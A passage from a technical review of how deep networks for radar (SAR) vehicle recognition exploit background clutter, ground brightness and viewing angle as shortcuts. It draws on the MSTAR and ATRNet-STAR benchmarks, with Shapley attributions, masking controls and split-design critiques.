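Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to measure how much networks use each part of the image. If a network needs the vehicle and the clutter together, as Belloni's did for the T-72, hiding either one removes most of the score, so simple masking gives each of them nearly all the credit. Li and colleagues instead used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

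The "players" are the three regions: vehicle, shadow and clutter. Let v(S) be the network's raw score for the correct type when only the regions in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of regions, here three, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the gain from revealing region i when the regions in S are already visible. The first bracket is a weight. It works out as the share of all possible orders of revealing the regions in which exactly those in S come before i.

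Suppose a network gives these made-up scores for a picture of a tank:

| Visible regions | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 4 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 2 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 10 |
| Shadow and clutter | 3 |
| All three | 12 |

Three regions can be revealed in six orders. In two of them the clutter comes first and adds 2. In one it follows the vehicle alone and adds 10 − 4 = 6. In another it follows the shadow alone and adds 3 − 1 = 2. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 12 − 6 = 6. The average is (2 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 6 + 6) / 6 = 4. The same calculation gives 6.5 for the vehicle and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 12, the full score, so the clutter's share is 4/12, or 33%.

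The method can also measure how much more two regions contribute together than separately. In this example, the vehicle and clutter together contribute 4 more than the sum of their separate contributions, whether or not the shadow is visible.

Li and colleagues applied this to eight networks trained on MSTAR under the standard operating condition:

| Network | Clutter share | Vehicle share | Shadow share | Test accuracy |
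|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

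In four of the eight networks, the clutter contributed more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest test accuracy and the highest clutter share, so choosing a network by its MSTAR score would have meant choosing the one that depended most on clutter. Accuracy doesn't reliably track clutter use, however, since AM-CNN had the lowest clutter share and the third-highest accuracy. In seven of the networks, the strongest interaction between any two regions was between vehicle and clutter, which fits the pattern Belloni and colleagues found for the 2S1 and T-72.

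The shares are approximate, even though they are reported with decimals. Li and colleagues made a region "absent" by filling it with faint, nearly black noise and didn't retrain the networks, so their scores come partly from images unlike any in the training data, as Belloni's did. Peng and colleagues also calculated Shapley shares, but from a differently scaled score. They found a clutter share of 24% for A-ConvNet, compared with 36% in Li and colleagues' study. The two studies agree to within two percentage points for AM-CNN and MVGGNet, and both put the clutter's share between roughly a quarter and a half for every network they tested.

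### The brightness of the ground

What could a network be picking up in the clutter? Li and colleagues examined the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it:

SCR = 20 × log₁₀(mean vehicle pixel / mean clutter pixel)

The ratio is measured in decibels, and a vehicle whose pixels are on average four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR this ratio differs between vehicle types, and each type has about the same ratio in the test images as in the training images. A network can therefore use it as a clue without memorising any particular patch of grass. The ratio is partly a legitimate clue, since some vehicles reflect more strongly than others. But it also depends on the ground, and Li and colleagues note that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how it reflects.

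They tested the explanation by removing the clue. For each image, they drew a new ratio at random between 11 and 14 decibels and multiplied the clutter pixels by the factor that produced it, leaving the vehicle's pixels unchanged. For example, lowering an image's ratio from 17 to 12 decibels means multiplying its clutter pixels by 10^(5/20), or about 1.8. After this change, every vehicle type has roughly the same range of ratios.

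The clutter's share fell but not to zero, so brightness was part of what the networks had been using. The networks with the most adjustable parameters still relied heavily on the clutter. Li and colleagues attribute the remainder to texture, which survives when every clutter pixel is multiplied by the same factor, and suggest that larger networks can memorise more of it. The effect of size is hard to isolate because only the larger networks had been pretrained on photographs.

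In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the brightness clue in the ready-made MSTAR display pictures that many researchers use. In the pictures taken at 30°, the ground around the BRDM-2 is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1. A network trained on such pictures scored 97.2%, but its score fell to 65.3% when the contrast of the test images was balanced. When the training images were balanced as well, the score was 88.5%. Balancing changes the vehicle as well as the ground, so the ground does not account for all of the lost accuracy.

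### Putting the vehicles on different ground

Replacing the original ground with other ground is a more natural way to test whether a network uses it. The test image still looks like a radar image, with no large black area. The new backgrounds come from large scenes that the MSTAR programme recorded without target vehicles.

Geng and colleagues cut such scenes into pieces showing trees, roads, streams, buildings, parking lots and fields. They pasted vehicles of five types, with their shadows, onto randomly chosen pieces. Networks trained on the original images identified only 50% to 60% of these vehicles correctly, compared with 20% by chance. Some of that loss could come from the pasting or the harder scenery. But when they trained the networks on pasted images too, using separate pieces of ground for training and testing, accuracy rose above 90%. With two altered versions of each training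 image, accuracy was about the same as on the original benchmark. The pasted test images therefore still contained enough information to recognise the vehicles, but the networks trained on the original images had not learned to depend on it.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on all ten types. They also filled the background with black or random noise, or made the original ground darker or brighter by 3 decibels, a factor of about 1.4. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy networks trained in the ordinary way lost.

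| Network | Original accuracy | Black | Noise | Other real ground | Same ground, darker | Same ground, brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 55.5 | 27.7 | 47.6 | 32.1 | 50.8 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 62.4 | 28.0 | 48.9 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 78.2 | 53.4 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 72.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.4% | 73.4 | 68.0 | 56.7 | 34.8 | 51.0 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 85.9 | 41.5 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 68.4 |
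| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 83.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 36.4 | 54.4 |

For every network, black backgrounds lowered accuracy more than noise did, although both removed all the original clutter. The difference must be due to what replaced the clutter, which confirms the suspicion about blacked-out regions. It also suggests that Belloni's 33% with the clutter hidden overstates how much that network relied on the clutter.

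The last two columns are the most informative because the only change was to make the grass around the vehicle somewhat darker or brighter. A person would hardly notice, but the networks lost between 24 and 73 points. Weather could plausibly change the ground's brightness by that much, so a network like this might fail even at the site where its training images were taken.

### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to cut the vehicle out of its surroundings, and the 2004 study had already called for a strict separation. This works when the outlines are perfect. Peng and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained and tested on SARbake cut-outs lost no accuracy when the ground changed, because the cut-outs contain no ground. But a system in the field has to find the outline before it identifies the vehicle. When they drew the outlines automatically, the network scored 95.2% on the original images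 and 40.9 points lower on new ground.

Their own remedy changes the training rather than the test images. It uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns by comparing versions of an image. They copy every training image and replace the clutter in the copy with black or noise. The network is trained to identify the vehicle in both versions and is penalized for any difference between its internal descriptions of them, most heavily for the parts that change most. After this training, replacing the ground with other real ground lowered the six networks' accuracy by at most 4.8 points, and the clutter's Shapley share fell below 10% in all of them. Accuracy on the ordinary test changed by little more than a point. Brighter ground still lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points for the three networks designed for photographs.

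Dong and colleagues proposed a remedy based on causal inference, which tries to separate causes from correlations. They treat the background as a factor that distorts the link between the vehicle and the answer, and add a second network that learns to strengthen some of the first network's internal features and weaken others. On the standard MSTAR test, this raised VGG16 from 92.8% to 98.6% and ResNet-18 from 95.7% to 98.2%. VGG16 also improved on images taken at 30° and on unfamiliar versions of the T-72. None of these tests changed the ground. A network that had become better at using the clutter could also have scored higher on the standard test, so the gains there don't show that the method removes the shortcut.

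The same doubt applies to any method in which the network learns which parts of an image to emphasise. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* that a popular attention module, a component that learns this emphasis, strengthened the clutter in some MSTAR images. This isn't surprising, because emphasising the clutter helps on MSTAR. Their method, HDANet, therefore gives the network outlines during training and trains it to locate the vehicle as an extra task. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) tries to separate vehicle from clutter without such outlines.

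Another approach is to train on simulated images, where researchers control the ground. The public SAMPLE dataset pairs 1,345 measured MSTAR images with simulated versions of the same views. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe its simulated ground as a uniform rough surface in *Soft Segmented Randomization*. They randomly vary the brightness and graininess of that ground, and to a lesser degree those of the vehicle, so that a network can't rely on one kind of background.

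*IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared several remedies by training only on SAMPLE's simulated images and testing on the measured ones. Its own method, which suppresses clutter inside the network, scored 96.7%. An ordinary ResNet-50 with no remedy for clutter scored 93.8%, higher than HDANet (90.9%) and Peng's contrastive method (86.2%). Removing everything except the vehicle and shadow beforehand lowered the ResNet's accuracy to 70.1%, because the software that drew the outlines worked poorly on the measured images.

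The ordinary network was not trained on images of MSTAR's grass, so it couldn't have learned which patch went with which vehicle, but it still recognised more than nine in ten of the measured vehicles. When Jang and colleagues replaced the ground in the test images, its accuracy fell by only 6 points, to 87.7%. The networks that Peng and colleagues had trained on MSTAR lost between 48 and 73 points in a similar test. SAMPLE is easier in one respect, because every measured image has a simulated counterpart from the same angle. Even so, the comparison suggests that networks rely on clutter mainly because of their training images, and that an ordinary network will learn to recognise the vehicle if the ground doesn't indicate which vehicle is present.

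## ATRNet-STAR: the same cue in the dataset built to replace MSTAR

In 2025 China's National University of Defense Technology released ATRNet-STAR, a set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Liu and colleagues built it to replace MSTAR, which they criticized for, among other things, its "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They therefore recorded their vehicles in five scenes. But Shaya found that on the dataset's standard test, a network given only the background identifies the correct vehicle type 63% of the time.

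### Forty vehicles in five scenes

The types are 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. A drone carried the radar around each scene at heights of 120 to 400 metres, viewing the vehicles at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The images have a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres, at least twice as fine as MSTAR's. The radar used two frequency bands, X (as in MSTAR) and Ku, although the city images are X-band only. A radar wave can oscillate horizontally or vertically, and the radar recorded all four combinations of wave sent and wave received, known as polarisations. Each look at a vehicle in one band produced four images.

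| Scene | Vehicle types | Chips | Azimuth step | Use in the scene split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstone | 40 | 15,360 | 30° | Training |
| Bare soil | 11 | 4,224 | 30° | Training |
| City | 40 | 41,901 | 5° | Testing |
| Factory | 40 | 31,843 | 30° | Testing |
| Woodland | 11 | 4,047 | 30° | Testing |

The chips in the table add up to 97,375. Liu and colleagues give a total of 194,324, but Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, because the team published each one in two coordinate systems.

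Liu and colleagues took some precautions against a link between vehicle and ground. They moved the vehicles around in the city and the factory, imaged the factory several times, and cut out the chips with a random offset so that the vehicle is usually off-centre. But they write that they didn't move the vehicles often, because of the time and cost. They may not have moved them at all in the sandstone scene. It has 384 chips per vehicle type, one for each combination of 12 azimuths, 4 depression angles, 4 polarisations and 2 bands, so they didn't repeat any view with the vehicle in another place.

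### Two ways of dividing the same images

The dataset has several official splits. The standard one, SOC-40, randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing. Another, EOC-Scene, divides the same chips by scene, so networks train on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and are tested on the city, factory and woodland scenes.

A random split does not separate a vehicle from its patch of ground. For every test chip, three other chips show the same vehicle at the same moment in the other polarisations. If each of these has a 70% chance of landing in the training set, the chance that none does is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so about 97% of test chips should have at least one training chip with the same vehicle on the same ground from the same angle. Shaya declined to make any new random splits because chips from neighbouring azimuths are near-duplicates and would end up on both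 sides, a problem the official SOC-40 split already has.

Companion chips are also similar enough that training on one helps a network classify the others. In another of the official tests, networks are trained on one polarisation and tested on the other three. Liu and colleagues class this as an extended operating condition, and their two best networks scored 83% and 85% on it. Because the ground is the same in training and testing, those scores don't show that the networks recognise vehicles.

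The scene split uses test images whose ground does not appear in the training images. A network that has learned which vehicle stood on which patch of sandstone can't use that association in a factory yard.

### Hiding the vehicle

Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on each kind of input, as with MSTAR. In each 128-pixel chip, an 80-by-80-pixel square centred on the vehicle marked the area to hide or keep. The median vehicle fits in a 45-by-45-pixel box.

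Unlike in MSTAR, vehicles can be off-centre, and the square moves with them, so its position in the chip could reveal the vehicle type if, say, trucks tended to be nearer the edge. Shaya checked for this with a mask-position control, in which the network receives only a map of which pixels are hidden.

| Input | Random split | Scene split: held-out chips from the training scenes | Scene split: new scenes |
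|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On the random split, mask position alone scored 5.2%, about twice the chance level of 2.5%, so the vehicle's placement can explain only a little of the 63.3%. A network that recognised which of the five scenes a chip came from, and guessed among the types present there, would score only about 3%, because nine chips in ten come from scenes that contain all 40 types. The network that scored 63.3% must have learned differences between patches of ground within a scene.

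The chance-corrected background score was 0.70 on MSTAR. On ATRNet-STAR it is

(0.633 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025) = 0.62

Five scenes and four times as many vehicle types lowered the background score only slightly. Shaya also expresses the results as multiples of chance, which isn't a fair way to compare tests with different numbers of types, because no score on a ten-type test can exceed ten times chance. The multiples are about seven for MSTAR and 25 for ATRNet-STAR, which makes the newer dataset look much worse. The corrected scores are also only roughly comparable, because the mask covered 56% of the chip for MSTAR but at most 39% for ATRNet-STAR, leaving more background visible to the network.

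In the random-split runs, Shaya trained on at most 800 chips per type, less than half of the official training set. That is probably why the whole-chip score of 90.8% is lower than the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt trained on the full set. Shaya argues that the cap affects all the inputs equally, since every network had the same amount of data. The cap may also have made the shortcut look weaker than it is, because only about two thirds of the test chips would have a companion in another polarisation among the training chips, compared with 97% for the full set.

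### How a helpful cue becomes a harmful one

On the scene split, hiding everything outside the square raised accuracy on new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%. The gain was 8 to 9 percentage points in the city and the factory and 4 points in the woodland. On the random split, hiding the surroundings lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

Background ground can make a network misidentify a vehicle it would otherwise get right. Suppose a network gives each vehicle type points based on the vehicle and the ground, then picks the type with the highest total. In a chip from a training scene, a van earns 3 points for "van" and 2 for "truck", and the ground, where this van always stood, adds 4 for "van". The network picks "van" by 7 to 2. In a new scene, the van earns the same points, but the ground resembles a patch where a truck stood in training and adds 2 for "truck". The network now picks "truck" by 4 to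 3, though it would have picked "van" by 3 to 2 from the vehicle alone. It can't leave unfamiliar ground out of the score, because it has learned to treat ground as evidence and will match it to some similar training patch.

The background-only results fit this account. The background alone gave 75.6% accuracy on held-out chips from the training scenes but was almost useless in other scenes. Most of that accuracy probably came from the ground, though the "background" could also have contained evidence of the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15°, a tall truck's shadow extends well past the square, and the ends of a long bus might too. Such evidence should have remained partly useful in a new scene, as the vehicle did. This argument isn't conclusive, because shadows are harder to make out among trees and buildings.

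Misleading ground may not account for the whole 8-point gain. The test scenes contain walls and trees that cause bright echoes near the vehicle, which could confuse even a network that had never learned a shortcut. Hiding the surroundings removes those echoes too. A network trained on whole chips may also learn less about the vehicles, since it can get most answers right from the ground. Shaya's experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Training on the cluttered scenes and testing on the simple ones would help, because the test scenes would then contain few new objects to confuse the network.

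The background is a minor part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the training scenes and the new ones when the network was given whole chips, and by 64 points when the chips were cropped to the target. Some of the 64-point drop may still be due to the ground, because the vehicle fills only about a third of a typical 80-pixel square. Some of it comes from changes in the vehicle's own image. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle, and that echoes from tall objects can overlap it.

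No mask can remove an echo that falls on the vehicle. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *SAR-GTR*. Their method reduces each image to at most 40 bright points and classifies the pattern they form, which should discard most of the ground, but in woodland the points included echoes from the trees. It scored 92.2% on the random split and 31.2% on the scene split, about the same as Shaya's target-only network.

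The design of the scene split adds difficulties of its own. Its test set is four times the size of its training set, because most of the images come from the city and the factory. The large test set makes the scores more precise, and the training set was large enough for 96.8% accuracy in familiar scenes. The lack of variety in training matters more. Only 11 types appear on bare soil and the other 29 appear only on sandstone, so a network can't learn from the training data which features of those 29 stay the same when the ground changes. The city images also include azimuths missing from the training images, because the drone photographed vehicles every 5° in the city and every 30° in the training scenes. This seems to matter little, because accuracy was less than two points higher in the factory, where the step was also 30°.

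A developer with only the two training scenes would have had no warning of this. Shaya chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on held-out chips from those scenes, and that choice favours networks that use the shortcut.

### Scores on the random split and on new scenes

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on both splits. The networks' rankings on the two splits were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1 (1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation).

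| Network | Random split | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 91.7% | 18.0% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% |
| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% |
| MS-CVNet | 80.9% | 26.1% |

The two models that led on the random split each lost more than 75 points on new scenes. HDANet, which also learns to locate the vehicle, was seven points behind them on the random split but came first on new scenes. LDSF and MS-CVNet use the phase of the echoes as well as their strength, which Liu and colleagues think helps them tell vehicles from clutter. Shaya's target-only ConvNeXt came within three points of HDANet with no change to the network's design, but it needed the dataset's bounding boxes to locate the vehicle.

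### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt learned its basic features from photographs. A network first trained on a wide range of radar images might rely more on the vehicle. In *SARATR-X*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network of this kind on about 186,600 unlabeled images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other targets from 14 datasets. The network, also called SARATR-X, is a foundation model, meaning that it was pretrained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. During pretraining, it predicts the edges in hidden parts of each image from what remains visible. Li and colleagues gathered varied scenes partly to avoid MSTAR's background bias, but they also wanted the network to learn how targets relate to their surroundings, which could work against that aim.

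Shaya adapted SARATR-X to ATRNet-STAR and repeated the controls:

| Split and input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, whole chip | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Random split, background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes, whole chip | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes, target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| New scenes, background only | 6.0% | 6.9% |

The whole-chip scores on the random split were nearly equal, but from the background alone SARATR-X scored 4 points higher on ATRNet-STAR and 6 points higher on MSTAR. The advantage appeared with every random seed. SARATR-X was pretrained on 14 datasets, including MSTAR without its test images, so some of the MSTAR advantage might come from familiarity with that dataset's grass. ATRNet-STAR wasn't among the 14, so familiarity can't explain the result there. Pretraining on radar images also didn't solve the problem of a changed scene, where SARATR-X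 too did better without the surroundings.

Shaya suggests, but did not test, that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network to model the texture of terrain. Li and colleagues' design gives some reason to doubt this. To suppress speckle, they had the network predict edges instead of raw pixels, and they report that this removes texture and makes the network's higher layers rely less on texture. But clumps of vegetation and ruts also have edges, so the network could still learn about terrain from them. The two networks also differ in architecture and input size (Shaya enlarged the chips from 128 to 224 pixels for SARATR-X), so the pretraining may not be the cause.

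### Why the two studies rank the networks differently

Liu and colleagues are more favourable to foundation models. SARATR-X scored highest in their tests, both on random splits and on changes of band and polarisation, and they take its results as evidence that large datasets are valuable. Several of them, including Weijie Li and Li Liu, also created SARATR-X. But they write that they found no good method for handling changes of scene or viewing angle, and on this they agree with Shaya.

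The studies do disagree about which network handles new scenes better. Liu and colleagues put SARATR-X 3 points ahead of ConvNeXt, and Shaya put it 6 points behind. One likely reason is that they retrained different amounts of the network. Shaya retrained all of SARATR-X, while Liu and colleagues kept some of the lower layers of networks like it fixed because retraining everything tended to cause overfitting. Li and colleagues had also seen overfitting when they adapted SARATR-X using five examples per type, and they retrained only its last six blocks for their main classification results.

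This can explain only part of the 9-point swing. SARATR-X scored 2.7 points lower in Shaya's tests than in the official results, while ConvNeXt scored 6.3 points higher, so ConvNeXt accounts for most of the swing. The way Shaya prepared the images may have helped ConvNeXt. Shaya stretched each chip's contrast to a common range, which removes some of the brightness differences between scenes, and shifted and mirrored the images during training. Shaya did the same for SARATR-X, but the two networks needn't have benefited equally. Shaya used one training recipe per network, didn't search for better settings, and advises against reading much into the ranking.

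A cleaner test of radar pretraining would keep the network design fixed. Liu and colleagues' results allow this for whole chips, because they also tested HiViT, the design on which SARATR-X is based, without the radar pretraining. The pretraining raised accuracy from 86.8% to 96.4% on the random split, but only from 15.8% to 19.5% on new scenes. In the woodland, it lowered accuracy from 3.8% to 2.7%. Nobody has yet published the matching background-only comparison, which would show whether the pretraining itself makes a network better at exploiting the ground.

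## Viewing angle as a cue to vehicle type

The angle from which the radar views a vehicle can also become a cue to its type. This happens when a dataset has images of only some types at a given angle, because anything that reveals the angle then narrows down the type. The problem extends beyond benchmarks because recognition systems rely on libraries of reference images, and few libraries cover every vehicle from every angle.

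### How the image changes with depression angle

A steeper view shortens the shadow and increases layover. SAR positions an echo by its travel time, and the top of a vehicle is nearer to the radar than its base, so the top appears shifted towards the radar. A point at height h is nearer by h × sin(depression angle), while moving one metre along the ground changes the distance by cos(depression angle). In an image projected onto flat ground, the shift is therefore

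layover = height × tan(depression angle)

For a vehicle 3 metres high, the two effects are:

| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 11.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

At 60°, the roof's echoes land more than 5 metres in front of the vehicle, where they overlap echoes from the ground. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting parts all change fastest at steep angles, but does not test this. The formulas support this only for layover. Shadows change fastest at shallow angles, shortening by 6 metres between 15° and 30° but by little more than a metre between 45° and 60°.

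The brightest reflecting parts also change with viewing angle, sometimes within a few degrees of azimuth. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) compares simulated images of Slicy, MSTAR's metal test object, with the measured ones. At a depression angle of 45°, six reflections dominate when the azimuth is about 1°, but three of them are gone at about 4°.

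### Near-duplicate images

Images one degree apart are usually much more alike than that. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports that MSTAR has images of each vehicle at almost every degree of azimuth, and the radar forms neighbouring images from largely the same arc of echoes. If a researcher split one vehicle's images at random, with 70% for training, 91% of test images would have a near-duplicate in the training set. The chance that both of a test image's immediate neighbours landed in the test set would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. A network could then score well by matching each test image to its near-duplicate, without learning what the vehicle looks like from other sides.

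In one of ATRNet-STAR's official tests, Liu and colleagues trained networks on azimuths from 0° to 60° and tested them on the other 300°, so most test images had no training images from nearby angles. ConvNeXt scored 21.1%, down from 96.0% on the random split, and the best of the ten networks scored 29.0%. ConvNeXt did worst between 240° and 300°, at 10.6%, and best between 300° and 360°, at 36.6%, probably because most vehicles have similar left and right sides, so views from 300° to 360° are roughly mirror images of the training views.

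Near-duplicates explain only part of the drop. The networks also had fewer training images in this test (about 18,600, compared with 68,000 in the random split), and those images didn't show most sides of the vehicles.

### How little the angle varies in MSTAR

In MSTAR's standard test, the training set still includes images taken from nearly the same angle as the test images. The two-degree difference in depression angle between the two sets lengthens a 3-metre-tall vehicle's shadow from 9.8 to 11.2 metres and changes its layover by about 11 centimetres, which is less than the radar can resolve.

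Only four vehicle types have public images at 30°, so larger changes of angle can be tested only on those. One common test uses all four. The depression test that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list as the most referenced uses only the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23/4, at 15°, 30° and 45°.

Scores on these tests can be very high. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* reports 99.7% at 30° for its own method and 91.4% for an ordinary network, even though both were trained at 17° with a fifth of the labels deliberately wrong. With the same share of wrong labels, the ordinary network scored only 86.4% on the standard ten-type test, where the angle hardly changes.

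A 13° change can't have made the vehicles easier to recognise. Guessing is easier with four types than with ten, but after correcting for this, accuracy is still higher at 30° (0.88) than on the standard test (0.85). The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of vehicles. The ten types include pairs that are easy to confuse, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, while the four types are a tank, a scout car, a self-propelled gun and an anti-aircraft gun. In the three-type test, where only the angle varies, accuracy tended to fall as the test angle moved away from 17°.

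ATRNet-STAR includes all 40 vehicle types at four depression angles, and accuracy fell as the test angle moved further from the training angle. Liu and colleagues' best network on the official depression test, again ConvNeXt, was trained only at 15° and scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°.

### Accuracy with a fixed amount of data

To test whether training at more angles helps, Shaya gave every network 230 chips per type, divided equally among its training angles. A network trained at one angle got all 230 there, and a network trained at two got 115 at each. Without a fixed total, adding a second angle would also enlarge the training set, and either the new angle or the extra images could explain a rise in accuracy. The smallest group in the dataset, which has 236 chips, set the limit.

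Four angles can be combined into 14 training sets that leave at least one angle out for testing. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small three times on each set and tested it at every angle left out. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The number of training angles made almost no difference. At a 15° gap, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three.

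These averages mix easy and hard test angles, so it is clearer to take each test angle separately:

| Test angle | Best single training angle | Accuracy with that angle | Accuracy with all three other angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 30° | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 30° | 45° | 71.9% | 68.1% |
| 45° | 30° | 71.0% | 66.6% |
| 60° | 45° | 41.6% | 36.7% |

Spreading the same number of images over three angles lowered the score by 4 to 5 points every time, because fewer images came from the most useful angle. Spreading them can still make sense for a team that doesn't know which angles it will face. A network trained only at 15° scored 22.4% at 60°, while one with half its images at 45° scored 38.6%, because 45° is closer to 60°.

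More training images at the same angle seem to help little when the test angle is much different. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt was trained on more than twice as many images at 15° as Shaya's. It scored 9 points higher at 30° and 4 points higher at 45°, but 1 point lower at 60°. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough.

Shaya summarizes the loss as 15 to 20 points for every 15° of gap, but accuracy fell much more than that over the first 15°. Networks trained at one angle averaged 87% on held-out images from that angle and 58% at a 15° gap. The 87% may be inflated, because the held-out images came from the same pool as the training images and Shaya also used them to choose the best version of each network. ATRNet-STAR's angles come in 15° steps, so nobody can use it to measure the loss at a gap of 5° or 10°.

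The size of the gap between training and test angles also doesn't fully predict accuracy. A network trained at 45° did better at 15°, a gap of 30°, than at 60°, a gap of 15° (47.4% against 41.6%). Accuracy was highest when networks trained at 30° were tested at 45°, and vice versa. This fits the geometry, since shadows change most below 30° and layover changes most above 45°.

The input to these networks was the whole chip, including the ground. The ground may therefore explain part of the accuracy that remains when the viewing angle changes, because the networks recognise the same ground, and part of the accuracy that is lost, because the ground looks different. A background-only control at the unfamiliar angles would help separate these effects.

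### When only some types are missing at an angle

In the fixed-budget experiment, every type lacked training images at the test angle. Real libraries are more likely to lack them for only some types. Shaya simulated this by dividing the 40 types into four groups of ten and withholding each group's test-angle images in turn. Those ten types had all 230 training chips at one angle, say 15°. The other 30 types had 115 chips at 15° and 115 at the test angle, say 60°.

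The missing types had exactly as many training images, at the same angle, as in the earlier experiment. Only the other types' images had changed. The missing types nevertheless did worse:

| Training angle of missing types → test angle | Accuracy when all types are missing at the test angle | Missing types' accuracy when the other 30 have images there | Accuracy of those other 30 types | Missing types' images assigned to one of the other 30 |
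|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At the 45° gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. For one group of ten missing types, accuracy was 2.7%, about the same as chance. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing types' images to one of the 30 types with images at 60°, compared with the 75% expected from random assignment among all 40 types.

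The last column counts all of the missing types' images, including those the network got right. At the 45° gap, about 98% of its wrong answers (89.5 out of 91.0) named one of the 30 types, compared with 77% if it had guessed evenly among the 39 wrong types. The effect also appears at the smaller gaps. The 68.7% in the middle row is below 77%, but it makes up 96% of the wrong answers. At the 15° gap, the share of wrong answers is 84%.

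Shaya's explanation is that the network has learned to use the appearance of a viewing angle as evidence of vehicle type. Every training image with the short shadows and strong layover of a 60° view shows one of the 30 types, so the network can treat these features as evidence against the other ten without making any mistakes in training.

Suppose the training set includes images of a truck at 60° but none of a bus at that angle, so the network learns that a 60° view favours "truck" over "bus" by 20 to 1. In a test image of the bus at 60°, the vehicle's shape favours "bus" by 4 to 1. If the network treats angle and shape as independent evidence, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "truck", and it misclassifies the bus even though the shape favoured the correct answer.

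Resemblance between images could produce the same errors. A bus at 60° may look more like a truck at 60° than like a bus at 15°, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would then choose the truck without having learned which types appear at which angle. Shaya's experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, hiding the ground would not remove the viewing-angle cue, because layover and the bright reflections change the image of the vehicle itself.

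The overall score does not show the drop in accuracy on the ten types without images at 60°. If all 40 types are equally common at that angle, overall accuracy is (30 × 68.6 + 10 × 9.0) / 40, or about 54%, compared with 22% when no type had images at that angle. A developer who added images of 30 types would see the overall score more than double while accuracy on the other ten fell by more than half. Reporting accuracy separately for each type and angle would show the drop.

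The errors also make the system's other answers less reliable. Under the same assumption, at least 23% of the 60° images that the network labels as one of the 30 types would show one of the missing ten. MSTAR's public release has similar gaps, with images at 30° and 45° for only four of its ten types. A network trained on all of it could learn that a steep view rules out the other six.

### Deferring to an analyst

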